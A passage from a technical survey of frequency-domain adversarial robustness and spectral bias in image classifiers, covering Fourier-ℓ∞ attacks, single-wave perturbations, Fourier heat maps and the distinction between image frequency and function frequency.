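| Convolutional, two layers, full width | 1.10 | 0.034 | 0.0011 | 0.034 |

The convolutional network's ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞ radii are 10% larger, but its ℓ2 radius is 29 times smaller and its ℓ∞ radius is more than 800 times smaller. These values are limits that a network would approach very slowly during training, because the constant frequency grows only 10% faster than the others.

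### Kernel size and depth

In *The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Adversarial Robustness*, an ICML workshop paper, Boland and Pinson (2025) use the theory of implicit bias to derive upper and lower bounds that relate the robustness of a linear convolutional network to its kernel size and depth. They conclude that robustness falls as kernels become wider and networks deeper. Their experiments on popular image datasets closely followed the predicted trends.

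Their conclusion about kernel size agrees with the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii for (3, 1, 1, 1), but the ℓ1 and Fourier-ℓ∞ radii rise with kernel size, so the conclusion can't hold for every norm.

We can test the conclusion about depth on the same image, with two-weight kernels in every convolution layer.

| Convolution layers | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius | Fourier-ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.00 | 3.24 | 1.67 | 2.50 |
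| Two | 5.43 | 3.14 | 1.58 | 2.71 |
| Three | 5.69 | 3.08 | 1.54 | 2.85 |
| Two, at the poorer local minimum | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

When training finds the best solution, adding layers, like widening kernels, lowers the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii and raises the other two. If training instead ends at the poorer local minimum, where every kernel subtracts neighbouring values, the network is less robust in all four norms.

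With full-width kernels, depth can reduce all four radii even at the global minimum. For the earlier training images (3, −1, 3, −1) and (3, 1, 3, 1), both with label +1, going from two layers to four lowers the ℓ1 radius from 6 to 4, the ℓ2 radius from 4.24 to 2, and the ℓ∞ radius from 3 to 1, as well as lowering the Fourier-ℓ∞ radius. The two-layer predictor uses only two pixels, whereas the four-layer predictor has a single frequency and so has to use all four. The argument that depth reduces robustness therefore depends less on the choice of norm than the argument that larger kernels do.

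### Matching the architecture to the attack

If designers know which norm will limit the attacker, they can choose an architecture whose implicit bias suits that norm. In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) studied this choice for adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks. They compared gradient descent directly on the weights β with gradient descent on a diagonal network that computes ⟨u₊² − u₋², x⟩, where the squares are entrywise. Both models can represent every linear predictor.

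Under gradient flow, training β directly leads to the smallest ℓ2 norm that keeps the score of every perturbed training example at 1 or more. The diagonal network instead reaches a stationary point of a problem equivalent to minimizing the ℓ1 norm under the same constraints, provided its loss goes to zero. Because the ℓ1 norm is dual to the ℓ∞ norm, the diagonal network's bias matches attacks with an ℓ∞ limit. By the same reasoning, the bias of a two-layer convolutional network with full-width kernels matches attacks with a Fourier-ℓ∞ limit.

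The mismatch can reduce robustness on new data. In one simulation, the inputs had few zeros and the labels depended on most of the input values. The methods generalized about equally well after ordinary training, but after adversarial training on small datasets, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack differed between methods by more than 20 percentage points. Gradient descent on β did worst.

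Minimizing the attack's dual norm does not always give the best robustness on new data, though. Tsilivis and colleagues derived bounds on the error under attack that favour a small ℓ2 norm, even against ℓ∞ attacks, when each input has few nonzero values but the labels depend on most of them. In linear models, adversarial training amounts to minimizing the algorithm's own norm plus a multiple of the attack's dual norm, and this multiple grows with the perturbation budget ε. At the largest ε at which a linear predictor can still classify every perturbed training example correctly, all the maximum-margin solutions coincide, so the algorithm's bias no longer affects the result.

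Sign gradient descent uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, trained against ℓ∞ attacks on handwritten digits with ε = 0.2, it beat ordinary gradient descent by an average of 4.11 percentage points in accuracy under attack. For convolutional networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks on the same digits, ordinary gradient descent gave the higher accuracy under attack.

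## Attacks built in the Fourier basis

Faghri and colleagues designed an attack that uses the perturbations that, according to the theory, a two-layer linear convolutional network withstands best, whereas researchers usually design attacks to fool models as easily as possible. Their Fourier-ℓ∞ attack searches for the most damaging perturbation whose Fourier coefficients all have magnitude at most ε. It works on any classifier with a gradient.

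### One step of the Fourier-ℓ∞ attack

Each step has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels.
2. Take its Fourier transform ĝ.
3. Keep the phase of each coefficient and set its magnitude to ε, which gives δ̂[k] = ε ĝ[k] / |ĝ[k]|.
4. Transform δ̂ back into pixels and add the result to the image.

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does the same with pixels, keeping the sign of each gradient entry and setting its size to ε. Fourier coefficients are complex, so the Fourier version keeps each entry's phase instead of its sign.

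The result is a real image because step 3 preserves the symmetry between k and D − k, as in the worst perturbation of a linear predictor. Rounding errors leave small imaginary parts, which Faghri and colleagues discard.

One step finds the worst perturbation for a linear classifier, but a nonlinear classifier's gradient changes as the image changes, so the attack takes several steps. If the sum of these steps exceeds the limit ε at some frequencies, a projection shrinks the coefficients there to magnitude ε without changing their phase.

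The four-pixel example shows that a perturbation can use every frequency at full strength and still change only one pixel. The fully connected network's predictor, β = (1/4, 1/12, 1/12, 1/12), gives x = (3, 1, 1, 1) a score of 1. All of β's Fourier coefficients are positive, so the worst perturbation is δ̂ = −ε(1, 1, 1, 1), or δ = (−2ε, 0, 0, 0) in pixels. The four waves add up at the first pixel and cancel at the others. At ε = 2 the image becomes (−1, 1, 1, 1), whose score is zero.

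### Restricting the attack to a band

Faghri and colleagues replace the single number ε with a separate limit for each frequency, so that they can restrict the attack to coarse or fine patterns. A limit of zero excludes a frequency. The limits at frequencies k and D − k must be equal, or the perturbation would not be real-valued.

For a linear predictor, the budget needed to bring the score to zero is the score divided by the sum of |β̂[k]| over the permitted frequencies. The table gives this budget for x = (3, 1, 1, 1).

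| Permitted frequencies | Fully connected | Convolutional, two layers, full width |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 3 |
| k = 0, the constant pattern | 4 | 3 |
| k = 1 and 3, one cycle | 6 | impossible |
| k = 2, strict alternation | 12 | impossible |

Narrowing an attack's frequency band never makes the attack easier, so a comparison between bands depends partly on how many frequencies each contains. In an image, only a quarter of the frequencies are at or below half the maximum both horizontally and vertically. A low-frequency attack limited to that quarter has a third as many coefficients to work with as a high-frequency attack that uses the rest.

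Other attacks restrict frequencies and also limit how much the pixels can change. Faghri and colleagues say that Sharma, Ding and Brubaker had already combined the two in 2019. This makes the attacks easier to compare with ordinary ones, but they no longer test the norm in the theorem.

### Results on CIFAR-10 in 2021

Faghri and colleagues built their attack into AutoAttack and applied it to CIFAR-10 classifiers. In their main example, the attack fooled a model with standard training at a budget of 8/255, whether it used all frequencies or only high ones. With only low frequencies, it failed at that budget, so they raised the budget to 50/255. The high-frequency perturbations concentrated on fine details of the object, while the low-frequency ones extended across the image. Further examples used 15/255 for high frequencies and 45/255 for low ones, so these budgets are illustrations, not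 measured thresholds.

They also tested 25 models from RobustBench. One was trained normally, ten were trained adversarially against ℓ∞ attacks and eight against ℓ2 attacks, and six were trained against common corruptions such as noise and blur. For each model they reported a maximal ε, the largest budget at which accuracy under attack was at most one percentage point below ordinary accuracy. They searched for it in steps of 0.5/255, with 20 attack iterations and no restarts.

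This definition uses test images and allows about 1% of them to fail, so it is looser than the robust radius in the theorem, which requires every training example to keep its label. It can also overestimate robustness, because an attack may miss a perturbation that would have worked.

Models trained against corruptions had a maximal ε similar to that of the adversarially trained ones, and at 20/255 every model had almost no accuracy left. Faghri and colleagues describe perturbations of this size as perceptually small. On a 32 × 32 image, a coefficient of 20/255 gives a wave that changes each pixel by at most 1.25/255, but the attack can combine about 500 such waves in each colour. With every coefficient at its limit, the perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of about 4.3, nearly nine times the usual budget of 0.5, and the root-mean-square change per pixel value is 20/255, compared with the usual ℓ∞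 budget of 8/255. These perturbations are also large by ordinary measures, so the collapse at 20/255 is weak evidence of a special vulnerability to Fourier attacks.

### Attacks on newer models

*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis et al., 2026) compares three attacks on standard models and on RobustBench models with more recent defences. One is Fourier PGD, a version of projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly follows the gradient and returns to the permitted set. Fourier PGD filters the image in the Fourier domain before computing the gradient, but limits the perturbation in the pixel ℓ∞ norm. The paper's proposed attack uses Gabor patterns, waves confined to one part of the image.

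The table gives the average percentage of adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the one used to create them. AutoAttack and Fourier PGD had budgets of 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, RobustBench | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabor | 74.5 | 63.4 | 96.5 | 85.1 |
| AutoAttack | 33.6 | 30.9 | 90.1 | 44.4 |
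| Fourier PGD | 32.8 | 32.1 | 74.2 | 46.0 |

Filtering in the Fourier domain gave almost no advantage over AutoAttack. The Gabor attack did much better, and Kouni and colleagues attribute this to the match between Gabor patterns and the features different networks use. The Gabor attack's budget may also have helped. They chose it so that the set of permitted perturbations had the same volume as the ℓ∞ set, but sets of equal volume can have very different shapes. If the Gabor set were a sphere, its radius on CIFAR-100 would be an ℓ2 norm of 0.84, well above 0.5, and an attacker could concentrate the entire perturbation on a few pixels.

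*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports band-limited attacks on Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. At each step, the attack removed all frequencies outside the chosen band and then limited every pixel change to 8/255. On 400 questions, the success rate was 79% with low frequencies, 82% with high frequencies and 81% with no restriction. The model therefore did not show the resistance to low-frequency attacks seen in the CIFAR-10 example, at least at this pixel limit. A smaller limit might still reveal a difference between the bands, since random noise alone changed about half of the answers in every band.

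Neither experiment limits the Fourier-ℓ∞ norm, so neither provides a newer value of the maximal ε.

### Probing with one wave at a time

Another way to test a network is to add a single wave to every image and count how many predictions change. In *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) used this method, the single Fourier attack, to create universal perturbations, which fool a network on many images. The attacker only has to choose a frequency, and can try each one on a batch of images and observe the predicted labels. The attack needs no access to the network's weights, gradients or training data.

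The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed under the best wave and under random noise with the same ℓ∞ limit, which was 30/255 for MNIST and 10/255 for the CIFAR datasets.

| Dataset | Perturbation | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Noise | 0.1 | 55.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Wave | 0.4 | 90.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.0 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
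| CIFAR-10 | Wave | 63.3 | 82.3 | 72.2 | 50.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 13.0 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wave | 83.4 | 93.7 | 95.8 | 72.3 |

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato used the same wave against four architectures. It changed 35–50% of predictions at 10/255 and 62–76% at 20/255, while random noise changed at most 20%. Universal perturbations that other researchers had optimized with access to a network changed 46–65% at 10/255.

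Changing a single pixel by the full brightness range had almost no effect on any network. On CIFAR images, this change has about the same energy as a wave of amplitude 10/255 but spreads it over all frequencies. A frequency-sparse linear predictor would also respond more strongly to the wave than to the pixel change if the wave matched one of its frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, plotted the results of such probes as a Fourier heat map, with one point per frequency. For each frequency, they added a wave of fixed ℓ2 norm to every colour channel, with a random sign, and recorded the error rate. They used a norm of 4 on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 test images, and 15.7 on ImageNet, with the whole validation set. These norms correspond to amplitudes of about 45/255 and 25/255, so their CIFAR-10 waves had 4.5 times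 the amplitude of those of Tsuzuku and Sato.

A Wide ResNet with standard training on CIFAR-10 was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training, or adding random noise to the training images, made the same architecture much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones. Yin and colleagues confirmed this trade-off by testing the models with random noise of norm 8 restricted to a frequency band. When the noise was in a 3 × 3 block of the lowest frequencies, the standard model had less than half the error rate of either of the other models.

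Tsuzuku and Sato found ImageNet networks most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones. Yin and colleagues report sensitivity at all but the lowest frequencies, but their ImageNet maps cover only the central 63 × 63 frequencies, up to 31 cycles across the image out of a possible 112. The findings are compatible because the maps exclude the highest frequencies.

Yin and colleagues expected a targeted search to find low-frequency adversarial examples easily, because the standard model was not robust to most low frequencies even on average. They therefore argued against expecting defences that remove high frequencies, such as JPEG compression, to work against worst-case attacks.

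A heat map doesn't predict a network's response to every perturbation with a given spectrum. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog. Its heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy on images with the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. Fog differs from the noise in how its waves line up with each other and with the image, and a heat map doesn't measure this because it is made by testing one wave at a time.

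Researchers still use these maps to compare training methods. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) averages the accuracy loss across all frequencies to compare ResNet-18 networks with most of their weights removed.

### Built into convolution or learned in training

Tsuzuku and Sato attribute the success of single-wave attacks to the structure of convolution. A circular convolution multiplies each wave by a number and leaves its frequency unchanged, so waves are its eigenvectors whether the filter is trained or random. For a given ℓ2 norm, the perturbation that changes the layer's output the most is therefore a single wave.

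They proved that this also holds for stacks of convolution layers without nonlinear steps, including stacks with many channels, skip connections or normalization. If a layer skips positions or averages neighbouring outputs, its most sensitive direction can combine a few waves that look alike at the lower resolution. The proofs assume circular padding and do not cover max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

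Small kernels also explain why the sensitive frequencies form clusters. Tsuzuku and Sato trained 3 × 3 kernels to respond as strongly as possible to one chosen wave and found that the kernels also responded strongly to waves of similar frequency.

However, these proofs concern the output of the convolution layers, not the final score. The dense last layer can combine the waves into any linear predictor β, including one that is not especially sensitive to any wave. A wave of ℓ2 norm 1 can change the score by √2 |β̂[k]|, while the worst perturbation of that norm changes it by ‖β‖₂. The two are equal if β consists of that wave alone. If β is spread evenly over 1,024 frequencies, the wave has only 4.4% of the worst-case effect. A single wave is therefore an efficient attack on a linear network only if the predictor is concentrated on few frequencies. The theory of implicit bias explains how training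 can produce such a predictor.

Tsuzuku and Sato's comparison with a fully connected network doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. That network, with two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, showed no comparable sensitive spots in most cases. Both explanations predict this, because the network has no convolutions and linear fully connected networks have no preference for few frequencies.

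Convolution alone does not make a network vulnerable to Fourier attacks. On MNIST, three of the four convolutional architectures almost never changed their predictions, although the waves were three times as strong as on CIFAR-10, where the same architectures were vulnerable. Tsuzuku and Sato suggest that networks find the true signal more easily in such simple images.

The maps of Yin and colleagues show that, for a fixed architecture, training also affects which frequencies a model is sensitive to. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, measured sensitivity from the Fourier transform of the input gradient and found that it depended on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers* (2022) reports that gradient spectra were much closer to the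 spectra of the training images in adversarially trained models than in standard models.

More recent models show similar effects. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, strengthened its first layer's response to low frequencies and weakened its response to high ones. In *FastDINOv2* (2025), a frequency-based training schedule reduced errors at low-to-middle frequencies but increased them at middle-to-high ones.

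These findings still don't rule out the structural explanation, which says that the sensitive directions are waves but leaves open which waves they are. A better test would train two copies of a convolutional network from the same random weights, one in full and one with its convolution filters frozen. Waves are eigenvectors of the convolutions in both copies. In a two-layer linear network with frozen filters, however, gradient descent minimizes the ℓ2 norm of the last layer's weights, which is

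√( Σₖ |β̂[k]|² / |ŵ₁[k]|² ).

This is a weighted ℓ2 norm, so it doesn't favour a sparse β̂. If the filter is frozen at (2, 0, 0, 0), which copies the image, the four-pixel example gives the same predictor as a fully connected network, and that predictor uses all four frequencies. If the filter is trained too, only one frequency remains in the limit. Single-wave attacks should therefore work about equally well on the frozen-filter and fully trained copies if the structure of convolution is responsible, and clearly better on the fully trained copy if training is. With nonlinear networks, the comparison should use only images that both copies classify correctly, because freezing the filters would probably reduce accuracy.

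### What a successful attack shows

If an attack succeeds, the classifier's robust radius on that image is no larger than the size of the perturbation. Whether that size is large or small depends on the norm. On a 32 × 32 image, for example, a Fourier-ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to turn one pixel from black to white but not to brighten the whole image by 8/255, while a pixel ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows only the brightening. A model that withstands 8/255 in one norm but fails at 8/255 in the other is therefore not necessarily less robust in the second norm.

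The single-wave attacks also far exceed the Fourier limits. A wave of amplitude 10/255 on a CIFAR image has a coefficient of 0.63, eight times the limit at which all of the RobustBench models had failed. A single wave concentrates its energy in one frequency, whereas the Fourier-ℓ∞ limit forces an attacker to spread energy across many. A frequency-sparse predictor should be vulnerable to concentrated attacks and comparatively resistant to spread-out ones, so the success of single waves does not contradict the theory.

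Photographs contain much stronger coarse patterns than fine ones, which complicates comparisons between frequency bands because the same ε is a smaller relative change at low frequencies. If the amplitude in an image falls in inverse proportion to frequency, a fixed ε is ten times as large relative to the image at ten cycles as at one. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) therefore measures each change in amplitude as a percentage of the original amplitude at that frequency. By this measure, the low-frequency attack at 50/255 could be a smaller change than the high-frequency attack at 8/255.

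Testing at a single budget can also hide differences between models. At 20/255, all 25 RobustBench models had close to zero accuracy, so that result can't be used to rank them. Scionis and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy over a range of budgets, which shows where each model begins to fail and how quickly its accuracy falls.

The theory claims that, on the same training data, no linear classifier has a larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius than the two-layer convolutional network. Because this claim is about relative robustness, even a complete curve for one deep network could not test it, and neither can that network's failure at 20/255 or its success at a lower budget. The RobustBench comparison cannot test it either, because all of its models were convolutional and differed mainly in how they were trained. A test requires training convolutional and fully connected networks on the same images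 and measuring their radii in both the Fourier-ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. If the linear theory extends to these networks, the convolutional network should have the larger Fourier-ℓ∞ radius and the fully connected network the larger ℓ2 radius.

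## Frequencies of the image and frequencies of the learned function

The Fourier transforms so far run over pixel positions and describe how coarse or fine a pattern is, whether that pattern is a predictor β or a perturbation δ. Research on neural networks also uses "frequency" for how quickly a network's output changes as its whole input varies, which is a property of the function f that the network computes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, call the first image frequency and the second response frequency, while other papers call the second function frequency. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, warn that many researchers confuse the two.

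### Two transforms

A grey 32 × 32 image x, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1, has an average brightness a(x) and a checkerboard contrast c(x). We get c(x) by multiplying the pixels by +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern and averaging the results.

| Function | Image frequency of the pattern it responds to | Function frequency |
|---|---|---|
| a(x) | lowest | lowest |
| c(x) | highest | lowest |
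| sin(100π a(x)) | lowest | high |
| sin(100π c(x)) | highest | high |

The weights of c(x) form the finest pattern that the pixels can hold, but c(x) is linear, so doubling a perturbation doubles the change in c(x). The function sin(100π a(x)) depends only on the coarsest pattern, uniform brightness, so adding a checkerboard to the image doesn't change it. But brightening every pixel by 0.01 reverses the function's sign, and brightening every pixel by another 0.01 restores its original value.

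The transform that measures function frequency runs over the space of all inputs:

f(x) = ∫ f̃(ω) e^(i⟨ω, x⟩) dω.

The frequency ω has one entry per pixel, so it is also an image. Its direction is the pattern along which the output oscillates, and its length ‖ω‖₂ determines how fast the output oscillates. For both sines in the table, every entry of ω has magnitude 0.31 and ‖ω‖₂ is 9.8, so only the arrangement of the signs differs. The Fourier transform of a linear function is zero everywhere except at ω = 0, whatever its weights, so function frequency can't distinguish a coarse linear predictor from a fine one.

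### Spectral bias

Spectral bias, which Xu and colleagues call the frequency principle, is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions of the input before quickly varying ones. *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) explains it for ReLU networks, which divide the input space into flat-sided regions and compute a linear function in each. With D inputs, the Fourier transform of the network's function at frequency ω falls off like ‖ω‖^(−D−1) in almost every direction, but only like ‖ω‖^(−2) in directions perpendicular to the faces between regions, where the slope changes abruptly.

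The size of the transform also depends on the network's steepest slope, which cannot exceed the product of the layers' spectral norms. Training increases these norms gradually, so the network can express strong high-frequency components only late in training.

Rahaman and colleagues tested this with a six-layer network that had to fit a sum of ten sines with 5 to 50 cycles. The network learned the slow sines first, even when the fastest had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Random changes to the trained weights damaged the fast components much more than the slow ones. In a test on pairs of MNIST digits, they added a sine wave to the labels, sin(κ‖x‖₂), where ‖x‖₂ is the length of the image vector. When the wave was fast, the error on clean validation labels fell early in training and rose again later, as the network began to fit the wave.

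The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed training points along a flower-shaped curve in the plane and trained a network to fit sine waves along the curve. The network learned high-frequency sine waves more easily when the flower had more petals, because a function that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane.

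### Why slow components come first

The kernel explanation applies to very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The network's output is then nearly linear in its weights, and training with a squared loss follows a simple rule:

1. Collect the errors on all the training examples in one vector.
2. Form a matrix H whose entry (i, j) is the inner product of the output's gradients, with respect to the weights, on examples i and j. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel.
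3. Each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector of H by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the eigenvalue.

The time needed to learn a component is therefore proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the component's eigenvalue. In *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated the eigenvalues for a two-layer ReLU network with data spread evenly around a circle. The eigenvectors are sines and cosines. For an odd number of cycles n ≥ 3, the eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n², so a wave with 15 cycles takes nine times as long to learn as one with five.

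In their experiments, training time grew like n^1.94 for a shallow network and n^2.11 for a deep residual one. On a sphere in three dimensions it grew roughly like n³, and the predicted exponent rises with dimension. *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) also derives convergence rates for two-layer ReLU networks from these eigenvalues.

Xu and colleagues gave a different argument for a network with one input and one hidden layer of tanh units. A smooth activation function has little strength at high frequencies, so when the weights are small, error at a lower frequency almost always produces a larger gradient than error at a higher one. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the link between smoothness and learning speed to deeper networks. According to the review *Spectral methods* (2026), the kernel account explains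 spectral bias only "for certain situations".

### Measurements in image classifiers

Calculating a function's Fourier transform over thousands of pixel values takes too much computation, so researchers measure the function's frequencies indirectly. Xu and colleagues averaged each image's label with the labels of nearby images to get the low-frequency part of the target function, and treated the remainder as the high-frequency part. Small networks and VGG16, a standard convolutional network, fitted the low-frequency part first on MNIST or CIFAR-10.

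Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, gradually blended one image into another and recorded how the network's output oscillated. As CIFAR-10 training progressed, the function became smoother between images of the same class and less smooth between images of different classes, so a single number for a network's function frequency can hide opposite trends. More accurate models showed a larger gap between same-class and different-class smoothness.

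To test when this bias is useful, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, replaced ReLU with activation functions optimized for each dataset. They measured complexity by how much the output rises and falls along a straight path between two inputs, which correlates closely with a Fourier measure. For classification on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the learned activations improved accuracy very little, and those that started from ReLU ended up close to GeLU, a common smooth variant of ReLU. But when networks had to output the class number as a numerical value, more complex functions were more accurate. The preference for simple functions therefore suits a particular task rather than images in general.

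Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, related learning order to the images themselves. They studied kernels that depend only on the lengths of two images and their inner product, as the neural tangent kernels of wide fully connected networks do. For a polynomial of degree d in the principal patterns of the data, their approximate eigenvalue is

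λ = c_d · γ₁^(α₁) · γ₂^(α₂) ⋯,

where γᵢ is the variance of pattern i across the dataset, αᵢ is the degree in that pattern, and c_d depends on the kernel. They proved the formula for normally distributed data in two limiting cases and found that it predicted kernel eigenvalues well on real image datasets. Fully connected networks outside the kernel regime also learned polynomials of CIFAR-5m, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, in the predicted order.

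### Neither bias implies the other

Fully connected networks have a spectral bias but no built-in preference among image frequencies. Reversing the sign of every other pixel swaps low and high frequencies but does not change the images' lengths or inner products. A wide fully connected network therefore learns equally fast from the original and the altered images.

Conversely, a linear convolutional network can be frequency-sparse without being biased toward slowly varying functions, because it can represent only linear functions. Whether the network keeps a frequency also depends on its strength in the data, whereas the ReLU network of Rahaman and colleagues learned low-frequency sines first even when they were weak.

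Adding nonlinear units to a convolutional network produces a spectral bias. In *On the Spectral Bias of Convolutional Neural Tangent and Gaussian Process Kernels*, Geifman, Galun and colleagues (2022) proved that wide ReLU convolutional networks favour low function frequencies. However, these networks learn high-frequency functions of a few pixels much sooner than fully connected networks do, especially if the pixels are close together. The eigenvalues of their kernels fall with function frequency at a rate that does not depend directly on filter size. In linear convolutional networks, by contrast, filter size determines whether training favours solutions that use few image frequencies.

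### What each predicts about perturbations

Image-frequency sparsity predicts which patterns fool a classifier, while the frequencies of the learned function f indicate how large a perturbation must be. If |f| never exceeds A and f contains no frequency ω with ‖ω‖₂ above Ω, then its slope is at most ΩA by Bernstein's inequality. The ℓ2 robust radius at x is therefore at least |f(x)|/(ΩA).

The two sines in the table show the difference. At a peak, where the output is 1, the bound guarantees a radius of 1/9.8, or 0.10. The actual radius is 0.16 for both, because each pixel must change by 0.005 to bring the output to zero. But the most efficient attack is a uniform change in brightness for one sine and a checkerboard for the other.

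ReLU networks contain arbitrarily high function frequencies, so the bound does not apply to them exactly. It also does not cover linear functions, which are unbounded. The linear classifier c(x) has a function frequency of zero, but an image with c(x) = 0.005 has the same ℓ2 radius under it as under the sines, 0.16.

Xu and colleagues suggest that high response frequencies can cause adversarial examples, since a small change in a pixel can then change the output greatly. But adversarial examples can also occur without high response frequencies. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear digit classifier, which had none, and fooled it on almost every image.

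### When the two frequencies interact

Fine detail in photographs is usually faint, which links image frequency to function frequency. Suppose a coarse pattern varies between −1 and 1 across a dataset, and a fine pattern between −0.1 and 0.1. A sine needs ten times the function frequency to go from −1 to 1 over the fine pattern's range as over the coarse pattern's range. If the labels depend on the fine pattern, a classifier with bounded output must therefore change quickly along it. A linear function can use the fine pattern without a higher function frequency, but it needs a slope ten times as steep.

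In the formula of Karkada and colleagues, a pattern's higher variance can outweigh a function's greater complexity. For the kernel e^(⟨x, x′⟩), every c_d equals 1. If a coarse pattern has a variance of 0.1 and a fine one a variance of 0.001, the eigenvalue is 0.01 for a quadratic function of the coarse pattern and 0.001 for a linear function of the fine one. Gradient descent therefore learns the quadratic function about ten times as fast as the linear one. Among linear functions, learning speed depends only on the variances. Godfrey and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same dependence on variance in deep linear networks and called it principal component bias.

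Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested whether image frequency and function frequency interact in CIFAR-10 networks. They added a sine of fixed function frequency to the labels and varied the image pattern along which it oscillated. The networks fitted the sine most readily along patterns of low but nonzero image frequency. Photographs vary less along fine patterns, which leaves the same sine less room to oscillate. They mention this as a possible cause, along with the density of the training data and the convolutional architecture, but do not determine which is responsible.

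### Arguments that move from one sense to the other

Some papers apply a result about functions to images. Godfrey and colleagues, for example, summarize experiments on spectral bias as showing that ReLU networks "learn low frequency modes of input data first". But Rahaman and colleagues' experiments concern modes of the target function, and the input in their main test was a single number, which has no image frequency. Godfrey and colleagues' representation-cost argument doesn't rely on this summary.

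He and colleagues state that networks learn the low frequencies of the function first, while the order for image frequencies depends on the dataset. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* (Lin, Gao and Sang, 2022) likewise attributes the learning order mainly to the strength of each frequency in the dataset.

Other papers use the term "spectral bias" for image frequencies, sometimes to mean a preference for high frequencies rather than low ones. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) measures spectral bias by accuracy on images with some frequencies filtered out. *Natural Jammers* (2026) uses the term for reliance on high-frequency image components, and *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses it for the weight that CLIP places on middle and high image frequencies. These claims do not contradict Rahaman and colleagues, nor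 do the earlier theorems on learning speed support them.

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) explicitly connect image frequencies to function frequencies. They argue that using fine features in natural images requires a rapidly varying function. They define complexity using a function's derivatives, but they can't compute these for a large model. Instead, they blend only the coarse or only the fine parts of two images and measure how much the output varies. Their measure of simplicity bias is the ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity.

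This does not hold in general. By their measure, the linear function c(x) has a ratio of zero and counts as maximally complex, while sin(100π a(x)) has an infinite ratio and counts as maximally simple. The argument is more plausible when the labels depend on faint, fine detail, but the measure doesn't show whether they do.

Their robustness results also suggest caution. They smoothed the activation functions of two CLIP models, trained them further on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 0.03. Lower settings in the table mean smoother activations.

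| Activation setting | ResNet-50: coarse/fine ratio | ResNet-50: accuracy under attack | ResNet-101: coarse/fine ratio | ResNet-101: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (ReLU) | 1.59 | 41.2% | 0.57 | 33.9% |
| 0.9 | 2.01 | 40.7% | 0.64 | 35.5% |
| 0.8 | 2.24 | 28.1% | 0.58 | 22.4% |
| 0.7 | 2.39 | 26.6% | 0.85 | 22.7% |

ResNet-50 was less accurate under attack when the ratio was higher, which Chang and colleagues interpret as evidence that robustness needs complex functions. But ResNet-101 had almost the same ratio at settings 1.0 and 0.8, while its accuracy fell by a third. Chang and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in the ratio at 0.8. Smoother activations may also give the attack more useful gradients, which would lower the measured accuracy even if the true robust radii stayed the same.

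An earlier measure, based on how much the output varies along whole paths between images, barely changed across these settings. Chang and colleagues consider this a weakness of the measure, because coarse differences dominate it. The results would fit equally well if the models used different image patterns across settings but their outputs varied about as quickly overall.

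## Tests of the frequency bias in nonlinear networks

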